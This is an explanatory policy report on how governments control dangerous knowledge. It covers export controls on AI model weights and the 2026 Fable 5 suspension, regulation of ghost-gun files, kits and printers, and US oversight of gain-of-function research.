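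Mark and Scher think American courts would probably protect AI algorithms as speech but would not protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They expect a licensing system for releasing AI models to survive a legal challenge if Congress creates it. Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to the public.

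### Skill that documents do not carry

A published design is less dangerous if its readers lack the skill to carry it out. That skill can include tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and can't fully write down, like how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers said that computer programs only approximated a nuclear explosion, so they also relied on judgement, which took years of working beside experienced colleagues to develop.

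MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared the early bomb programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Neither country built its first bomb faster than the United States had. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if all design and testing stopped for long enough, the skill would die with the last designers and nuclear weapons would be, to some extent, uninvented.

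The comparison is weaker than it looks, because both countries also had to build the plants that produced the plutonium, which took years regardless of what their designers knew. A later American case isolates the role of know-how better. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified warhead material that it had stopped making years earlier. Engineers followed the old records, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the new, cleaner process removed an impurity that the original process had depended on, though the original workers had not known that it mattered.

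In the 1960s, however, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public sources, and within about three years they had a credible design. But they never had to build it, and tacit knowledge seems to protect a weapon's manufacture better than its design. This makes skilled people a more sensible target for controls than papers, which supports vetting researchers and licensing technical assistance.

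### Files that work at once

Someone who steals a model's weights needs little of the developer's skill to use them. Given suitable software and enough chips, the copy performs as well as the original. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency singled out weights because a model's basic design is often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training new weights is much harder. The agency also feared that a model could supply some of the expertise missing from documents by helping non-experts troubleshoot a chemical or biological weapon. NTIA, a US government telecommunications agency, points out that a developer who publishes weights can't take them back.

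Training methods are closer to traditional know-how. Someone who steals a model's weights still needs skilled people to produce the next model, unless the stolen model can do their work. Companies also guard these methods for commercial reasons, and Anthropic had passages removed from METR's report on its research.

The January 2025 rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, was the first to put model weights on the American control list. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they had taken at least 10^26 computing operations to train. Sending the weights to any country required a licence, with an exception for companies from close allies that stored them securely. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, shows that the rule also covered weights that foreigners had trained on controlled American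 chips, including those of models they had only modified.

Published weights were exempt, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. This was consistent with the general rule on published information, and a licence requirement could not have recalled weights that were already public. But a developer that would need permission to send a model to a single foreign customer could publish it worldwide without permission.

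Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS removed it as part of its new rule on data centres, according to Holland & Knight. Since nobody had to comply, there is no evidence of whether the control would have worked.

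### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law against two AI models that were not on any control list. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which requires a particular company to get a licence for a specified export. Commerce had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. This one covered Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes as the same model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including its own foreign staff in the United States.

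The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak could help someone build a working cyber weapon. He also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

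On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks.

Export law was the stated basis for the suspension, but it is doubtful that the law allowed it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Commerce cited. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using this second power to require a licence for every foreigner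 anywhere.

It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the weights or the source code. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. The Harvard essay expects the government to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distilling a model would not make every use of it a release.

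Rozenshtein describes a more promising argument for the government, which is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking everything, the government would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

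An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later. BIS then made a similar claim in its November rule on data centres. The bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its authority, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau could reverse that position without a new law. The Remote Access Security Act, one of the bills then before Congress, would supply some of the missing authority.

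By December 2026, the United States had no standing export control on model weights, though Commerce could still send another letter. It also had a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models before release, following an executive order in June. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the system leaves out models with published weights. In August, officials told AI companies that they were considering adding such models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*.

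### What the controls cost

Universities argue that secrecy slows the research it is meant to protect, because scientists find errors by checking one another's work. Universities also depend on foreign students, who can study elsewhere if a licence takes too long. In 2006, after universities and companies objected, BIS abandoned proposals to tighten the deemed-export rule. One would have judged researchers by their country of birth, so a Canadian citizen born in Iran would have counted as Iranian.

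Britain's vetting scheme is one example of how much such controls can grow. The Foreign Office rejected more than 1,000 scientists and postgraduates in 2022, up from 13 in 2016, according to figures The Guardian published in 2023. These figures don't measure how much dangerous knowledge the scheme protected or how much good research Britain lost, and they leave out people whom the scheme deterred from applying.

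The harms of the Fable order were easier to see, since every customer lost access. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to. A review might have caught the problem with foreign employees, which Commerce took two weeks to correct.

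Enforcement is difficult because a conversation in a laboratory leaves no shipping record. Authorities rely heavily on institutions to police themselves, and the cases that surface tend to involve people who had been warned or had already asked for permission. In 2014 Intevac, a Californian equipment maker, agreed to pay $115,000 after letting a Russian employee see controlled technology while his licence application was pending. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* concludes that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint, since inspectors can trace a machine by its serial number but have no equivalent for software.

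Defenders reply that export law has always covered intangible technology. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out their argument that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Defenders can also point out that the exclusions exempt most university research, and that even a partial control may delay the spread of know-how.

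History partly supports them. Szilard's colleagues kept the graphite result from Germany, and classification held back centrifuge designs for about 15 years before Khan took them, so R Street's rule is too strict. In both cases a small group held the knowledge and wanted to keep it secret, which is also true of the weights of a closed AI model. But Khan left with incomplete plans for a machine that took Pakistan years to get working, whereas someone who copied a model's weights could be running it the same day.

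## Can gun-making files, printers and kits be regulated like guns?

Like stolen model weights, a file for a 3D-printed gun replaces much of the skill that its user would otherwise need. A 3D printer builds a solid object from a digital design, so a person who could never have made a gun by hand may be able to print one. Other people buy kits of gun parts and finish them at home. Both practices avoid gun laws that the US Congress wrote for factories and shops.

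### One part with a serial number

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires a federal licence for anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns. Licence holders must also keep sales records, conduct background checks and put serial numbers on their products, as the Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains. Tracking every part would have been impractical, so the Act singles out the part that holds the firing mechanism, called the frame in a handgun and the receiver in a rifle, and treats it as a firearm even when nothing is attached to it. Buyers can usually order the other parts by post without a background check.

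The serial number lets police trace a gun they have recovered. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the manufacturer where it sent the gun and follows the records to the dealer, who looks up the first buyer.

Federal law doesn't require a licence to make a gun for personal use. A home-made gun involves no dealer, so nobody checks the owner's background, and it usually has no serial number to trace. Most people with serious criminal convictions still may not own any gun, and a 1988 law bans guns that metal detectors can't find, but the police can enforce these rules only once the gun exists. This gap mattered little while few people had the tools and skill to make a gun. It matters much more now that kits and printers have made it easier to produce these untraceable weapons, known as ghost guns.

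### Following the files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down while officials decided whether publishing them needed an arms-export licence. The group complied, but people had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

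The department argued that posting a file on the internet exports it, because foreigners can download it. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights organisation, sued in 2015. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let Defense Distributed publish the files while the case continued. The judges reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were online, so temporary permission would in practice be permanent.

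The Trump administration settled the case in June 2018, agreeing to allow publication and to pay about $40,000 of the group's legal costs. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the change. In 2019 he ruled that the department had not properly explained its reversal.

The administration tried again in January 2020 by moving most civilian guns, and the files for them, from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's more lenient ones. Commerce does not normally regulate published information, but it still requires a licence to post files online that a machine can use directly to make a frame, a receiver or a whole gun. The Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files too, until an appeals court overruled him in 2021.

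These are export rules, so they do little to stop one American from giving a file to another. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, using encrypted transfers and screening out people abroad. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear a later case, claims millions of downloads from its earlier releases.

### New Jersey's ban

New Jersey targeted domestic distribution. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed, which took its files offline and then mailed them to customers on USB drives. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey except a licensed manufacturer files that can program a 3D printer to make guns or gun parts. Defense Distributed now screens out unlicensed New Jersey residents.

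The group argues that the ban violates its right to free speech. The Third Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, rejected its challenge in February 2026, in an opinion attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time to File a Petition* (2026). Earlier courts had treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Judge Cheryl Krause agreed that code can be speech but held that purely functional code is not. She noted that a bank robbery might teach an onlooker how to rob a bank but is still not protected speech.

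Krause's test considers the kind of code, who uses it, how and why they do, and what, if anything, it communicates. Defense Distributed's complaint listed file formats but didn't explain what most of the files did, and the group had declined a lower court's offer to let it add this information. The judges therefore never decided whether the gun files themselves are speech.

Defense Distributed's best argument is that its files are closer to blueprints than to machines. To make anything from them, the user also needs a printer, other software, materials and judgement, and people can study a design without printing it. The group says a court should first accept such files as speech, then consider their function when it asks whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict them. The group could still lose under this approach. In 2001 another appeals court treated a program for unlocking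 DVDs as speech but upheld the restriction on sharing it, because the restriction targeted what the program did.

New Jersey at first chose not to answer the petition. The justices asked it to respond, and it filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). As of early December, the Court had not decided whether to take the case.

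Even if New Jersey wins, its law will work best against publishers who use their own names. A company with an office and a bank account has reason to screen its customers, but an anonymous person uploading the same file from another country has much less to fear from the law.

### Following the kits

Kits are easier to regulate because somebody has to manufacture, advertise and ship them. According to Everytown, a gun-control group, Polymer80 was for years the largest online seller, and its kits often came with instructions and drill bits. Sellers argued that an unfinished frame was just a piece of plastic or metal, so they sold it without a serial number or a background check.

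In April 2022 ATF issued a rule to close this gap. A partly finished frame or receiver now counts as a firearm if someone can "readily" complete it, and so does a kit that someone can readily turn into a working gun. Sellers of these products need a licence and must follow the same rules as gun dealers. ATF uses eight factors to decide what "readily" means, including time, skill, equipment and expense. The rule doesn't stop anyone from making a gun at home from raw material or with a printer.

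Kit makers and gun owners sued, arguing that Congress had regulated guns and frames, not objects that might become them. A Texas judge threw out the rule in 2023, and an appeals court largely agreed. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, relied on how people ordinarily use words. People call an IKEA purchase a table before they assemble it, and a rifle is still a weapon when its owner takes it apart for cleaning. The 1968 Act also expressly covers starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet. According to the Federalist Society's summary of the opinion, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit contained everything needed for a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. Gorsuch applied similar reasoning to frames, and noted that ATF had treated some unfinished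 ones as firearms for decades.

He also warned, in a passage quoted by the Independent Institute, that some kits may be too incomplete or too difficult to assemble to count as weapons, just as a pile of logs is not a table. The challengers lost because they had attacked the whole rule, and the Court found that it lawfully covered at least some products.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had included weapons that could readily be converted but had not used such words for frames. He feared that ATF could use the majority's logic to treat the receivers of ordinary AR-15 rifles as machine-gun parts. Justice Samuel Alito dissented on procedure because he thought the majority had applied too demanding a test to a challenge to a whole rule, without hearing argument on whether that test was right.

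### The rule after *VanDerStok*

The Supreme Court decided only whether the 1968 Act allowed the rule, not whether the Constitution did. According to The Western Journal's *Trump DOJ Keeps Biden-Era Gun Rule*, the Trump administration reviewed the rule and decided in April 2026 to keep its definition of a frame or receiver, angering gun-rights groups.

On 17 August 2026 Reed O'Connor, the Texas judge who had thrown out the rule in 2023, held two of its main provisions unconstitutional. According to Josh C's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era 'Ghost Gun' Rule Unconstitutional*, O'Connor found the provisions too vague because ATF's eight factors have no fixed weights and the list is open-ended, so a maker can't know when a block of material becomes a firearm. He also found that they violated the right to bear arms. Under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, the government has to show that a gun regulation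 fits the country's historical tradition. The government cited early rules on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but O'Connor replied that these were meant to prevent accidents, not to make guns traceable.

The vagueness finding can be reconciled with *VanDerStok*, because a 20-minute kit can clearly fall under the rule even if nobody knows exactly where the rule stops applying. ATF could reduce the vagueness by setting a firmer threshold. The historical objection is harder to fix, because redrafting the rule would not create a tradition of similar laws. O'Connor wrote that Americans commonly made their own guns when the country was founded, and he found that the government had shown no early law similar enough to ATF's rule.

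O'Connor's order protects only Defense Distributed, the Second Amendment Foundation and the foundation's current and future members, and it covers four of Defense Distributed's products. Another Texas judge issued a similar order for several gun groups and their future members in a case over a 1934 law on weapons such as short-barrelled rifles, and anyone could qualify by paying $25 to join one of the groups. ATF later stopped enforcing the disputed provisions altogether, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law*. The agency could do the same with the frame rule, though the effects of O'Connor's order are easier to contain because it covers only four products.

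State laws also face court challenges. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Delaware's ban on unfinished frames and receivers violated the right to bear arms. Delaware has asked her to reconsider, arguing that requiring a serial number is at most an incidental burden, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling That Tossed 'Ghost Gun'*.

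### What the counts of recovered guns show

Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns to ATF for tracing in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). The 2023 figure is roughly one in twenty of all the guns submitted.

The count was already about 19,000 in 2021, so growth slowed from roughly 85% a year before then to about 20% a year afterwards. The federal rule took effect in August 2022, and several states had already passed restrictions. According to court papers in *VanDerStok*, the numbers had levelled off or fallen in New York, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Baltimore. Polymer80, which was also facing lawsuits from cities, closed in 2024.

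This timing is consistent with the rules on kits having worked, but doesn't prove it. Gun violence fell across the country over the same period. Part of the earlier rise also came from better reporting, as police learned to recognise ghost guns, and reporting couldn't keep improving at the same pace.

The counts have other weaknesses:

- Police decide which guns to submit, and some departments submit far more of their guns than others.
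- A recovered gun may come from a search or an illegal-possession case, so the count doesn't measure shootings.
- Officers can mistake a factory gun with its serial number ground off for a home-made one.
- A kit sold with a serial number no longer produces a ghost gun, so the count can fall even if just as many people build guns.

The last of these is partly a success, because police can trace the gun by its serial number and the buyer has passed a background check. But fewer ghost guns doesn't necessarily mean less crime, since some people who can't buy a kit will steal a gun or ask a friend to buy one.

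The federal report doesn't separate printed guns from kit-built ones, so nobody knows the national share of each. Thubron reports in *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers* that Everytown found recoveries of printed guns in 20 cities had risen by nearly 1,000% in five years. The number rose from about 30 guns a year to a little over 300, so printed guns were still few compared with the national total. Some people may have started printing because kits became harder to buy, but printers also became cheaper and better, and the figures can't separate these causes.

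The kit rule gave ATF a manageable number of companies to license, inspect and take to court. Gun files don't depend on such companies, because they can be copied for free and spread without anyone making money from them. Lawmakers who want to control printed guns have therefore focused on printers and on the people who possess the files.

### Printers that block gun parts

Governments can regulate 3D printers through their manufacturers, and a few companies, mostly Chinese, make most of the cheap ones. In May 2026 New York became the first state to pass a law that could require printers to block the printing of gun parts. Experts will develop standards for software that compares each design with a library of gun parts and rejects close matches. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, or later if the experts decide it isn't yet feasible.

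California followed on 26 September 2026, but its law may never take effect. According to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), the state must wait for ASTM International, a private standards body, to publish a standard for the blocking technology. If it does, the state's justice department must decide whether the standard shows blocking is feasible, and then has up to two years to write guidance or rules. The restriction on sales would begin a year later. If no standard appears by July 2029, the department can stop looking. Legislators also dropped an earlier plan for fines of up to $25,000 per violation.

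Both laws depend on software that can recognise a gun part from its shape. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* describes two possible methods. One compares a file with known gun designs, but small changes to a design may defeat it. The other uses trained software to infer an object's purpose, but it may confuse gun parts with ordinary tubes, brackets and levers.

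False alarms would be a serious problem because gun parts are presumably a tiny fraction of what people print. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and the software catches 99% of gun parts but wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. Out of a million jobs, it would stop 99 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects.

Many colour copiers are built to block the copying of banknotes, but gun files would be harder to block. There are few banknote designs, and governments print recognisable patterns on them. Gun designers have no reason to mark their files, and anyone can alter a design. Many printers also run on open-source software that owners can replace. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the requirement "censorware" and warns that it could lock owners into approved software and expose their private designs to inspection.

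Supporters can reply that the software would be useful if it stopped a teenager or an impulsive buyer who downloads a well-known file and presses print, even if it didn't stop experts. That aim is reasonable, but existing printers are exempt, and more than three million are already in use worldwide. Any effect would grow slowly as people replaced their printers, while the false alarms would affect every owner of a new one.

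### Punishing possession of the file

Some countries punish people just for having the files. In New South Wales, Australia, possessing a digital blueprint for making a gun on a 3D printer or milling machine has been a crime since 2015, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Licensed gun makers are exempt, and people who received a file without asking for it have a defence if they took reasonable steps to get rid of it. Singapore passed a similar ban in 2021. Canada's 2023 law is narrower because prosecutors must prove that someone had the file in order to make or traffic guns, or distributed it knowing that somebody intended to use it that way. The maximum sentence is ten years.

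Colorado considered a similar approach in 2026. People initially feared the bill would make it a crime to possess a file with the intent to make banned items, but Thubron reports that the final law focuses on people who print guns or gun parts. An American ban on possession alone would also face a stronger constitutional challenge than New Jersey's ban on distribution.

The European Union's firearms rules cover several essential parts, including the barrel, instead of just the frame or receiver, so a person who prints a frame still can't lawfully buy all the other main parts without a licence. A designer in Germany responded by publishing a design for a gun intended to avoid the regulated parts. That made the European rules easier to evade, though building the gun still takes more work and skill than assembling an American kit.

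The deterrent effect of possession laws is hard to measure because nobody can count the files on private computers. Police usually find these files while investigating something else. The laws do let police act before a gun exists, for example when they find a file and a half-finished print in the home of someone who has made threats. Canada's requirement that prosecutors prove purpose protects curious people and researchers but makes a case harder to bring when the file is the only evidence.

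## How have governments overseen gain-of-function research?

Rules on pathogen research have to apply before anyone knows what an experiment will produce, whereas a gun file describes a weapon that somebody has already designed. Governments, especially the US government, have mostly attached these rules to research grants, so the rules bind scientists who take public money but often don't cover anyone else.

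### What counts as gain of function?

Gain-of-function research, broadly defined, is research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. That includes a lot of ordinary biology, such as developing vaccine strains that grow well in the laboratory. The dispute is over a much smaller group of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or virulent.

Scientists do gain-of-function research to predict how viruses will evolve, design vaccines and prepare treatments, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If scientists know which changes help an animal virus spread between mammals, surveillance teams can look for those changes in the wild, and vaccine makers can start work sooner. Critics say that the same change may act differently in another strain, that many countries analyse samples too slowly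 to use the warning, and that safer methods can answer many of the same questions.

During the Covid-19 pandemic, American politicians asked whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, had paid for gain-of-function research in Wuhan through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit. The answer depended on the definition of gain-of-function research. NIH officials said it had not, because the official definition covered pathogens likely to spread widely among people, and nobody had shown that the bat viruses in the study could infect people at all. Critics used a broader definition and said it had, because the researchers had altered the viruses' properties.

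### Asilomar

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with a system that called for stronger containment for riskier experiments and deferred the most dangerous ones. NIH based guidelines on this system in 1976 and made following them a condition of its funding.

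The pause held because few laboratories could do the work, nearly all of them relied on public money, and the scientists had proposed the restrictions themselves. NIH later relaxed the guidelines as experience suggested the early fears were exaggerated. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the system dealt with accidents but not misuse.

The guidelines also left much of the review to each institution's own biosafety committee. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026). NIH had not adopted the draft by late November.

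### The bird flu papers

In late 2011, two NIH-funded teams reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

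An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the methods. The editors delayed the papers while governments looked for a way to share the methods only with people who needed them, but nobody found one. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The journals had published both in full by June.

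Meanwhile, the Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his manuscript abroad would export controlled technology. The European Union's list of controlled pathogens largely follows one kept by the Australia Group, an informal forum of exporting countries. Fouchier argued that the work was basic research and therefore exempt, but he applied for a licence under protest and got it in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

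The board and the Dutch officials acted after the experiments were over, when they could control only a text that many people had already read. Flu researchers stopped such experiments for about a year, until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. In February 2013, the US government set new conditions for funding H5N1 experiments. It also proposed that institutions review their own federally funded work on 15 listed agents and toxins, according to BioCentury's *U.S. releases stricter rules on dangerous pathogens research*.

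### Pauses and frameworks

In 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Francis Collins, who then ran NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers had been trying to develop laboratory animals for testing treatments.

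The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework. NIH would refer a proposal to a departmental committee if the work was likely to create an enhanced version of a pathogen that could spread widely and cause serious disease in people. By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. The committee met in private, so the public could not tell whether few scientists wanted to do such work or NIH referred too little of it.

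In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules, partly because of concerns about Wuhan. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, but that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2024), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter control, gave the rules an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects.

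On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 rules took effect, President Trump signed an order to replace them within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was ready. NIH then suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while several other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies.

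### The policy in force in December 2026

The administration missed its own deadline by more than ten months. It dated the new policy 20 July 2026 and announced it eight days later.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research could cause "significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making the agent more harmful, more transmissible or able to infect new hosts. The policy also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern and for work abroad by institutions or individuals of concern. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or individual of concern.

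| American rule | What it singles out | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of outcome with 15 listed agents | Federally funded researchers and institutions |
| Funding pause, 2014 | Experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Federally funded projects |
| Review framework, 2017 | Enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens | Projects funded by the health department |
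| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus any pathogen enhanced to have pandemic potential | Federally funded researchers and institutions |
| 2026 policy | Seven kinds of outcome with any biological agent | Federally funded researchers and institutions |

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such research. Earlier rules had required reviews or paused funding. Officials still have discretion under the new ban, because a footnote directs them to weigh the possible benefit of new treatments and vaccines against the harm.

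The ban applies now, but agencies have been slow to set up the reviews for less clear cases. They had 90 days, until 18 October, to create a single review body. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adopted the earlier date and kept flagged projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still described those requirements as pending. By then, some projects had been on hold for well over a year.

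### How a review works

Before applying for federal money, the scientist who leads a project must state in writing whether her proposal meets, or potentially meets, the definition of dangerous research. A proposal potentially meets it if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with more than a trivial likelihood. If she thinks hers might, a committee of at least five experts at her institution works with her on an initial analysis of risks and benefits. An official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful.

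If the funding agency is interested, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The agency also looks for dangerous proposals that applicants failed to flag. The new government-wide body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation, or 30 for emergencies and national security matters. The agency then decides.

The body has to decide whether the work is dangerous gain-of-function research, because the government will not fund such research. The risk plan therefore has to change the experiments so that no prohibited research takes place, not just strengthen containment.

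A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. If she doesn't, the government can withdraw her funding and bar her from federal life-science money for up to five years, and may also hold her employer responsible. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) adds that false certifications could expose institutions to claims under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who defraud the government.

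### Gaps in the design

Rules tied to grants affect only those who want the grants. In 2022, Boston University faced criticism over a coronavirus study, and its officials said the federal rules didn't apply because the study had received no federal money, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy narrows this gap by requiring institutions that receive federal life-science funding to report such research once a year, even if someone else pays for it. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules, though ignoring them may hurt its chances of getting federal funding later. The administration concedes that stopping all such research would require a new law, as Jones Day (2026) notes.

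In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA binding on everyone who did such work in the city, regardless of who funded it. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the law evidently did not drive the industry away.

American rules have even less effect abroad. The government can refuse to fund risky work at a foreign laboratory, but this also removes the reporting duties that come with the money, and a laboratory with another sponsor can continue the work.

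Lists of dangerous agents are clear but go out of date. The list of 15 agents included no coronavirus, although SARS had killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. The 2026 policy avoids this problem by covering any biological agent, but institutions now have to check all their life-science research, most of which has nothing to do with pandemics.

Lists of outcomes create a different problem, because reviewers must predict the outcome of an experiment that scientists have not yet done. In the Wuhan case, NIH later said that EcoHealth Alliance had failed to report promptly that an altered virus had made mice sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. Whoever was right, the reviewers had relied on a forecast, and they depended on the people they were supposed to oversee to report the result that might have changed their minds.

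The new policy still leaves the first judgement to the scientist and her employer, both of whom want the grant. Members of the institution's review committee must have no conflict of interest with the research they review, but they usually work for the same university. The argument for this arrangement is that scientists and their institutions know the work best, and that no federal office could read every proposal closely. As a check, the government-wide body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists reported no dangerous research, though the policy sets no minimum. If it audits that many, a scientist who hides something will run a real risk of being caught.

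### Too strict or too weak?

Virologists worry most about losing useful research. The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) also feared the country would be less prepared. The 2014 pause partly supports this concern, since NIH later exempted nearly half of the projects it had stopped. But the exemptions also show officials could correct an overly broad rule within a few years.

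Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes the riskiest experiments, welcomed the policy. He writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that the policy rules out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, as well as attempts to revive the 1918 flu virus. He points out that most of the seven outcomes appeared in a 2004 report to the government, so officials had a similar list for 22 years before they banned anything.

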